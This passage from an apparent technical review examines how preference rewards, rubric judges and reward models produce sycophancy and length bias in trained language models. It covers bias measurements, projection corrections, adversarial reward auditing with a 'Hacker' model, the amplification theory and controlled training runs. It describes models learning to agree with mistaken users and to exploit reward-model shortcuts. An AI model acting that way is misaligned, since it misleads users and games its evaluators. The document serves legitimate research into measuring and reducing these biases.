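At the end of training, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% with rubrics that emphasized the values and 36.93% with rubrics that emphasized their opposites. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so emphasizing the values raised the rate by about 2 points and emphasizing their opposites lowered it by about 1. All 20 pairs of rubrics differed in the same direction, and the widest gap was 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The gap was still growing at a steady rate when training stopped.

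The researchers chose the values to produce this effect, so the experiment can't show how often it happens by accident. With 20 values picked at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment also used only one small model and one training algorithm.

The mechanism is still relevant to developers who have replaced human labels with rubrics. A rubric for Zhipu's goal of "emotional intelligence" or Moonshot's goal of helpfulness could penalize correction, depending on its wording. Neither company has published the full wording, but their developers can at least check for this fault by reading the rubric, which they cannot do with a scalar reward model.

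### User profiles in the prompt

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect without training any models. They designed 3,298 messages to draw out sycophantic agreement, gave them all to 14 models, and varied what came before each message. Many assistants now add stored information about their users to the prompt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed author directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points.

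The rate rose in all 14 models, by anywhere from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. A long series of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points. When those questions came between the right profile and the message, the rate was only 2.42 points above the baseline.

The profiles were synthetic and more explicit than what real users usually reveal, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the responses and was also one of the 14 models.

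The study's three headline figures can't be used to rank the causes of sycophancy because each measures a different kind of comparison. The 10.6-point margin for HH-RLHF compares responses that raters preferred with those they rejected. The 2.95-point gap compares copies of one model trained on different rubrics, and the 6.97-point increase compares the same models with and without a user profile. A model's tendency to side with a user it has read about must also come from its training, possibly from preference data. The profile comparison does show that two evaluations of the same model can give different rates of sycophancy because one includes information about the user.

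### Five reward models under test

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five finished reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the Qwen3-8B version that Amazon used for Rufus-Air. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. The fifth is an older model that the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

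Their sycophancy test measures how much a reward model defers to an opinion stated in the prompt. For each model, they kept only the multiple-choice questions where it scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded how often the model favoured an answer that agreed with it.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
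|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best of the five sided with a mistaken user on almost a quarter of the questions it had previously got right. The DeBERTa model agreed with wrong suggestions about as often as with correct ones. Two of the models share a Llama 3.1 8B base but differ by more than 27 points, so a reward model's training data or method must matter a great deal.

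To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, where a solution can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words on average). A language model then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after a correction for length.

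| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |

Only the DeBERTa model showed the familiar preference for longer answers. It could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of normal length, but it picked the correct one 84% of the time when that one was much longer. Padding a correct solution had the opposite effect on the four newer models, making them more likely to prefer an incorrect one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove length preference, and Fein and colleagues conclude that these efforts can overcorrect. A reward model can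 reasonably penalize padding, but not so heavily that it prefers a wrong answer.

The direction of the length bias also depends on the task. Fein and colleagues had the reward models score 64 responses to each of several hundred open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval. All three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer responses, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13 within each prompt. Rufus-Air's reward model therefore gives lower scores to padded answers in mathematics but slightly higher scores to longer ones on requests more like those Amazon used it for, which makes Amazon's separate length penalty a sensible precaution.

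### Which biases a simple correction removes

The correction changes the reward model's internal representation of a response, a long list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$ from which the model calculates its score. For length, Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over padded solutions and over concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. The result is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed whatever part of each response's representation lay along it:

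$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If $\mathbf{h}$ were $(3, 4)$ and verbosity lay along the first axis, removing the verbosity component would leave $(0, 4)$. The score can then no longer depend on that direction, and the reward model does not need retraining.

For the Ai2 model, the correction cut the difference in accuracy between concise and padded solutions from 25 points to about 6. For Skywork's Llama model, the change was too small to be statistically significant. The DeBERTa model lost its length preference, and its accuracy on padded solutions fell to roughly chance because its scores had depended on little besides length.

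The same method removed almost all of the penalty for hedging. Before the correction, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 points when a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For some of the reward models, the method also reduced a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. Applying several corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point.

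The correction did not work for sycophancy. On BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks, Skywork's Qwen3-8B model gave in to wrong suggestions less often after the correction, with the rate falling from 36.5% to 16.0%. But correct suggestions also helped less often on questions the model had got wrong without a suggestion, with the rate falling from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, the correction made the Ai2 model more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion, raising the rate from 75.6% to 88.7%.

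A further test by Fein and colleagues suggests why. They trained simple classifiers on the reward models' representations and measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers separated padded from concise solutions with AUCs of 0.84 to 1.00, but their AUCs were only 0.49 to 0.77 for separating agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. If a reward model represents both kinds of agreement in nearly the same way, removing one also removes the other.

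The reward models' preference for the style of particular language models was also hard to correct. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Alibaba's models may therefore also influence other developers' products through this preference, in addition to their use as judges and teachers.

More complex methods may do better on sycophancy. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), Li, Cheng and colleagues at Alibaba train the reward model to predict human choices while reducing the information in its internal representation about a named bias. Unlike the correction above, this method can handle relationships that don't follow a single direction. They report that it reduces length, sycophancy and formatting biases. Developers have to specify the bias and label every training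 pair for it, so the method cannot help with a shortcut nobody has noticed.

### Length and sycophancy inside one reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found signs that the two shortcuts are related. They trained one model, the "Hacker", to get high scores from a fixed reward model by any means, and a second, the "Auditor", to recognise the Hacker's responses from the reward model's internal representations.

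In a two-dimensional plot of those representations, sycophantic and excessively long responses fell in "nearly identical regions", while responses that cheated on coding tests formed a separate cluster nearby. Such plots can distort distances, so the Auditor's performance is better evidence. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits with an AUC of 0.77, and one trained on length detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.75, but neither did much better than chance on coding.

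Part of this overlap may arise because the Auditor learned to recognise the Hacker's general writing style. The Auditor's examples of genuine responses came from the preference dataset, while its examples of exploits came from the Hacker. The Hacker's style would carry over from one kind of chat to another, but less readily to code.

Closeness inside the reward model also doesn't fully explain which habits spread in the Hacker. Training it to exploit the reward model through sycophancy raised its rate of length exploits from 8.1% to 35.2%. Training on length exploits raised sycophancy only from 36.2% to 41.8%, whereas training on coding exploits raised it to 58.7%, even though length is closer to sycophancy inside the reward model than coding is.

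The results were more encouraging when Beigi and colleagues put the Auditor to practical use, reducing the reward for suspicious responses while training Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. Without the Auditor, sycophancy reached 72.4% and the average response was 347 tokens long. An Auditor trained only on length exploits reduced sycophancy to 42.1%, and one trained only on sycophancy cut the average response to 178 tokens.

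### Length preference in language-model judges

Two tests from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 models as judges, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, on pairs of responses from MT-Bench, an established benchmark with human verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge.

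In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) instead built 50 pairs of responses, one a padded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer response minus the share where it chose the shorter. All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21.

| Judge | Net preference for the padded response (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
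|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Soumik's test of length preference is better because the two responses differ in little besides padding. In MT-Bench the longer response may be better or worse, and those differences in quality can hide a preference for length. The correlations are also suspiciously small, since with about 2,400 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around 0.02, positive or negative, even for a judge that ignored length. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of grading instructions.

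Soumik's sample is small, though. Claude Sonnet 4's score reflects a difference of six pairs, too few to establish that it prefers concise answers. Llama's score reflects a difference of 22 pairs, which is hard to attribute to chance. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges chose the longer, complete version at least 88% of the time.

Formatting had a stronger effect than length. Four of the five judges heavily favoured a response with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 such pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, so a judge can rely on a shortcut more than the people it replaces.

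### From a biased score to a trained habit

Researchers chose or constructed most of the examples in these tests, whereas in reinforcement learning an evaluator scores whatever the model currently writes. If all the responses to a prompt are about the same length, even a strong length preference has little effect on their relative scores.

Fein and colleagues found that padding reduced the accuracy of Skywork's Qwen3-8B reward model by 14 points on mathematics pairs they had constructed. They then had the same reward model choose the best of 64 solutions that a small Llama model had written for each of 807 problems. The constructed pairs had revealed a real fault, but correcting for length did not change how often the reward model chose a correct solution, which was 71.9% both before and after.

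Tests on fixed examples can also understate a problem. Choosing among 64 responses applies selection once, while reinforcement learning applies it over hundreds or thousands of steps, and each update changes the responses that the evaluator scores next. In Meta's rubric experiment, a gap of 0.34 points after 10 steps grew to 2.95 after 1,000. One theorem gives conditions under which optimization amplifies a small bias, and in training experiments, correcting one bias has sometimes shifted optimization pressure to another.

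## Theory of how a small bias in the reward grows in training

Training on a reward that slightly favours agreement can turn a model that sometimes accepts false claims into one that nearly always does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves when this happens and traces the cause to raters' choices.

### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

Their analysis starts from the standard objective for training on a learned reward. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

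$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ over the model's responses $y$. The second, based on the KL divergence, is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. (In the paper itself, $\beta$ stands for the inverse of this price.)

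If training could set the probability of every response freely, the best choice would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so the results sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

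Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing responses always earn 0.5 more reward than correcting ones. The odds of agreement start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.5/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

The bias in the reward is the same in every row, and it is modest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters pick the agreeing response 62% of the time. Liu and colleagues show that DPO has the same optimum, so the table also applies to a model trained directly on such pairs, if training reaches that optimum.

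### The condition for drift

Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact change in the rate of agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the starting model's rate of agreement, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the average over its correcting ones. The covariance is positive, and agreement rises, exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

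Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor $p(1-p)$ nearly eliminates the effect if the starting model is confident of the facts. This holds only under moderate optimization. With the same 0.5 gap, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time would agree 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, but 60% at $\beta = 0.1$.

When $\beta$ is large, the change is approximately $p(1-p)/\beta$ times the difference in average reward, so its direction depends only on which kind of response scores higher on average. As $\beta$ falls, rare responses with very high rewards have more influence and can reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1, while 95% of correcting responses earn 0 and 5% earn 3. Agreeing responses have the higher average reward, and at $\beta = 1$ their share rises from 20% to 26%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it instead falls from 20% to 8%, because training shifts most of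 the probability to the few corrections that earn 3.

### From raters' choices to the reward

Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can teach a reward model how to value agreement against correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore define labeller bias as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response in such pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

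The agreeing response is $y_1$, the correcting one is $y_0$, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. Theorem 4 assumes that raters' choices follow the same formula the developer uses to fit the reward model, such as Bradley–Terry. Under that assumption, the average reward favours agreement if and only if $B$ is positive.

A majority of votes for agreement doesn't guarantee that $B$ is positive. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so poor that they win only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet $B$ is about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average. Vote shares in preference datasets are therefore only a rough guide to $B$.

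Real choices rarely fit Bradley–Terry exactly. Theorem 5 allows for this by giving a minimum for the difference in average reward, $\Delta$:

$$\Delta \geq B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The average error in the reward model's predicted choice probabilities is $\varepsilon$, and all actual and predicted probabilities must lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the average error is 2 percentage points, the theorem guarantees a reward for agreement only when $B$ exceeds about 0.22. Some of the biases measured in human preference data could fall below that threshold.

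Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. Chatbot Arena collects votes this way. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture. Doing so would require independent raters to judge the same pairs.

### A penalty on agreement

Their proposed remedy subtracts an amount $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response endorses a false claim:

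$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the 20% example, $\lambda$ is 0.5 at every value of $\beta$, which cancels the bonus. If training would already reduce agreement, $\lambda$ is zero. By Theorem 6, this penalty keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate while changing the outcome of training as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. The penalty doesn't lower agreement below that rate, so the model in the example would still accept the false claim 20% of the time.

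Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all false claims. They haven't trained a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when selecting among sampled responses.

The penalty requires a detector that can identify both agreement and false claims. Fein and colleagues' reward models represented agreement with right and wrong users in nearly the same way, so it could be difficult to build the detector from a reward model's representations. The trained model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a claim through selective framing.

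Penalizing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that no score calculated only on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with a length penalty. Average length was 204 tokens with no penalty and 170 with the strongest, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers, while sycophancy did not change significantly. An agreement penalty might also have side effects that a test of agreement alone would miss.

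### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction of drift on factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate.

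Three open reward models trained on human comparisons scored the responses: a DeBERTa model with about 0.4 billion parameters, an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion, and Beaver-7B. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" The two instructions could also have changed the responses' length or tone, which may explain some of the gap.

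The researchers then divided the prompts by which kind of response scored higher. For each prompt, they sampled $N$ responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, and kept the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it scored higher and fell on the others. This confirms the predicted direction, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. The test mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses carries over to another model's ordinary ones.

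A version of Llama trained with reinforcement learning agreed with mistaken users more often than the fine-tuned version. This is consistent with the theory, but Shapira and colleagues used an existing checkpoint instead of training two versions that differed only in the reward's bias.

The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the theory doesn't predict that preference training always increases sycophancy. If very strong optimization made the model agree on exactly the prompts where the average reward favours agreement, its sycophancy rate would approach 30 to 40%. That would be an increase for a model that started at 20% and a decrease for one that started at 50%.

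### When a program also scores the response

The first theorem holds for any reward if $\beta$ is above zero and training reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues don't analyse mixed rewards, though they remark that a verifiable reward that favours agreement has been badly specified. How the theorem applies to reasoning-model pipelines therefore has to be inferred.

Suppose a program gives 1 point for a correct answer, and the preference reward adds 0.5 for agreeing with a false claim. Agreeing then lowers the total reward by 0.5. In the 20% example, the rate of agreement would fall to 8% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 0.2% at $\beta = 0.1$, so stronger optimization would make agreement rarer.

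A correctness check protects only correctness. A long proof and a short one both earn the point if they are correct, so the check does not reduce any preference for length. To offset a bias in the preference reward, the check must also score the same responses. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the rule-based rewards for reasoning and the preference rewards applied to different prompts, so a correctness check could not offset a bonus for agreement on a general prompt.

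The effect of a small bias also depends on how the developer combines the rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that if GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, only the total affects the update. A gain in preference can then offset a loss in correctness, although a gain of 0.5 can't outweigh a loss of 1. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each reward separately. If 20% of the rollouts agree with the false claim and the rest are correct, each agreeing rollout gets −2 for correctness and +2 for preference. With equal weights, these cancel, even if the original preference gap was only 0.01. A priority order like Microsoft AI's prevents preference from offsetting correctness in this way.

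### Short stages and training without a penalty

The theorems describe the model that training converges to, but a short preference stage may stop long before convergence. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) shows that optimizing under a strong penalty is equivalent to taking one small step from the starting model, which suggests a short stage has much the same effect as a large $\beta$.

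*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy verifiable rewards, offers a way to estimate the path. Its analysis treats the penalty as a force that pulls the log-odds of a bad answer back towards their starting value. Adding a constant push $d$ from the biased reward gives the change in log-odds after training time $t$:

$$L(t) = \frac{d}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\beta t}\right), \qquad L(t) = d\,t \ \text{ if } \beta = 0$$

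Here $t$ combines the number of updates with their size. For the model that starts at 20% agreement, with $d = 0.5$, the formula gives:

| Training time | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 40% | 85% | 97% |
| 50 | 40% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

The penalty hardly matters early in training, but later it determines where agreement levels off. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a penalty, the objective does not refer to the starting model. Nothing in the objective then stops the drift, and clipping limits only the size of each step, not the total distance. This calculation extends the theory, and real training will follow it only loosely because GRPO rescales rewards and all prompts share one set of parameters.

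In DeepSeek-R1's training, the 400-step limit on preference rewards probably did more than the KL penalty to contain any bias. DeepSeek set the KL coefficient to only 0.001 in the first round of reinforcement learning and kept most of that round's settings for the second. At that value, the optimum in the 20% example would be practically 100% agreement. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that after $i$ rounds with such resets, the optimum is the same as with a penalty of $\beta/i$, if each round converges.

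### When the grader is a judge with a rubric

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or model oversight, which can avoid raters' biases. Their account of labeller bias doesn't apply to a judge that never learned from labels, but the amplification theorem does, because a judge's preference for agreement raises $m_1$ just as a rater's would. In Meta's rubric experiment, the gap in inappropriate agreement widened throughout training, which fits this prediction.

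Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a rubric judge while training Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The judge's score rose by 0.5 whenever a response contained one chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and health questions. None of the features was length or agreement with the user.

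The feature took hold in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It didn't in the two that rewarded blessings in instruction following and the special format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because the model rarely produced these features. The theory assumes that training can raise the probability of any response, but GRPO can reward only responses that the model samples. If one response in 1,000 contains a blessing, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 responses will include one.

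Biases also took hold later when the feature tended to accompany poor answers. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and self-praise took more than 450 steps to take hold on either task. This fits the covariance condition, which depends on the whole reward, because the judge's ordinary score counteracted the bonus.

The size of the bonus mattered less than the theory suggests. A larger bonus made the model discover the feature sooner, but the special format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the format's difficulty, as Qwen3-4B produced it correctly only 66% of the time when asked for it directly. GRPO may also have reduced the effect of bonus size, because dividing by the standard deviation of rewards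 partly cancels differences in size.

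## Controlled training experiments that change only the reward

Training a small model on chat prompts with a preference reward model can improve its mathematics about as much as training it on mathematics with a verifier, and it improves open-ended answers far more. Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) found this by training copies of the same base models with one recipe, varying only the prompts and the grader. This separates the effect of the prompts from that of the grader, which developers' accounts of whole pipelines rarely do.

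### One recipe with different prompts and graders

Most of the runs start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba pretrained but did not train to be an assistant. Each run uses 5,000 prompts. The "math" prompts are competition problems, and the "web" prompts are questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering. The "chat" prompts are open-ended requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project.

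A program checks the final answers to the math problems, and a small verifier model checks answers to the web questions. The alternative grader is Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B reward model, one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested. It is not given a reference answer. Every run uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) without a KL penalty. PPO compares each response's reward with a second model's estimate of the expected reward, rather than with the rewards of other rollouts.

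| Prompts | Grader | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP (coding) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half math, half chat | Verifier for math, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 59.6 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
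| Half math, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All figures are percentages, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. The chat run scores 79.2 on MATH500 and the math-verifier run scores 79.8, a difference of three of the 500 problems, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concern mathematics or statistics. The math-verifier run scores slightly higher on AIME, which has harder problems, and about five points higher in coding.

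Replacing the verifier with the reward model adds only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the training prompts are math problems, compared with 12.7 when they are web prompts. Answers to a competition problem differ in little besides correctness, so the reward model has little else to reward. With the same reward model, the AlpacaEval score rises from 34.3 to 61.2 as the prompts become more open-ended.

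This gives developers a reason to keep a preference stage. More verifiable data doesn't replace it. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same web verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scores only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Adding preference rewards also doesn't lower other scores much. The run that uses a verifier for math and the reward model for chat has the highest MATH500 score in the table and scores 12 points higher on Arena-Hard than the run that uses only the math verifier.

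Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated four of the runs with Qwen3-8B-Base. The chat run scored 85.1 on Arena-Hard and the math-verifier run scored 69.0, while their MATH500 scores were within two points.

### Longer answers, and what style control leaves

The base model's median answer on AlpacaEval is 668 tokens long. The median falls to about 435 tokens in the verifier runs and rises to 729 in the chat run with the reward model. With the same reward model, the median is 400 tokens after training on math prompts, 528 after web prompts and 665 after the half-and-half mixture. The extra length therefore comes from combining the reward model with open-ended prompts. On MATH500, every run's median is within about 90 tokens of the base model's.

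The base model is an awkward baseline for answer length, though. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of its answers run to the 4,096-token limit, yet its median answer is only 613 tokens, and the verifier runs raise that median to about 735. Comparing the trained models with each other is safer. The chat run's median answer is about two-thirds longer than the math verifier run's on AlpacaEval and about a third longer on Arena-Hard.

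Most of the chat run's advantage remains after a correction for length. With Arena-Hard's style control, the chat run scores 77.0 and the math-verifier run scores 62.8, so the gap shrinks only from 15.2 points to 14.2. AlpacaEval's length correction reduces the gap more, from 38.0 points to 31.3.

These corrections answer the objection that the chat run won because its answers were longer, but they don't show that the answers needed to be that long. An answer can win on its content and still contain padding. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model gives slightly higher scores to longer AlpacaEval responses, so a preference for length may explain some of the increase. Comparing the chat run's answers with trimmed versions would help measure how much.

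### The judges' own preferences

Language models judge both open-ended benchmarks, so the chat run may partly have trained the model to write what those judges score highly. Wang and colleagues' experiments with biased rubric judges show that judged benchmarks can mislead. Their model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus, but it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5.

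Yin and colleagues' main judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct. As a check, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again.

| Run | AlpacaEval, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval, Gemini | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 | Arena-Hard, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

The chat run still leads, but its margin over the math-verifier run falls from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Some of the narrowing on AlpacaEval occurs because win rates near zero leave less room for differences, but the size of the benefit still depends on which model judges. Two language models could also agree because of a preference they share. Soumik found that two earlier Gemini models favoured padded answers.

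### Does the order of the stages matter?

NVIDIA has moved its preference stage several times, so it is useful to know how the order of training stages affects the results. Yin and colleagues tried both orders, each time starting the second stage from the model produced by the first.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
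| Web, verifier | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Math, verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, reward model | Web, verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

They conclude that the order of training decides which gain the model keeps, but the results support only a weaker claim. Training with the verifier first gives slightly better mathematics scores, but two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds differed by two points on MATH500, so most of that advantage could be chance. Finishing with the reward model also doesn't give the best AlpacaEval score.

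Much of the preference stage's effect survived later training. Training on math with a verifier after the chat stage lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2 and barely changed Arena-Hard. A developer who trains on human preferences early, as in the Cascade models, therefore probably keeps most of the benefit. Unwanted habits from that stage, such as overlong answers, might survive too, but Yin and colleagues did not publish answer lengths for these two-stage runs.

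### Suppressing length and getting overconfidence

A developer who wants the benefits of a preference reward without the extra length can subtract a penalty for each token. Lamparth and colleagues ran their length-penalty experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same Skywork reward model as Yin and colleagues and chat prompts from the same public collection, UltraFeedback. For a response of $n$ tokens, the reward was

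$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Four copies of the model were trained at each of three values of $\lambda$, for 600 steps each. At the strongest setting, an extra 100 tokens reduced the reward by 8 points.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
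| Factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers dropped under pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

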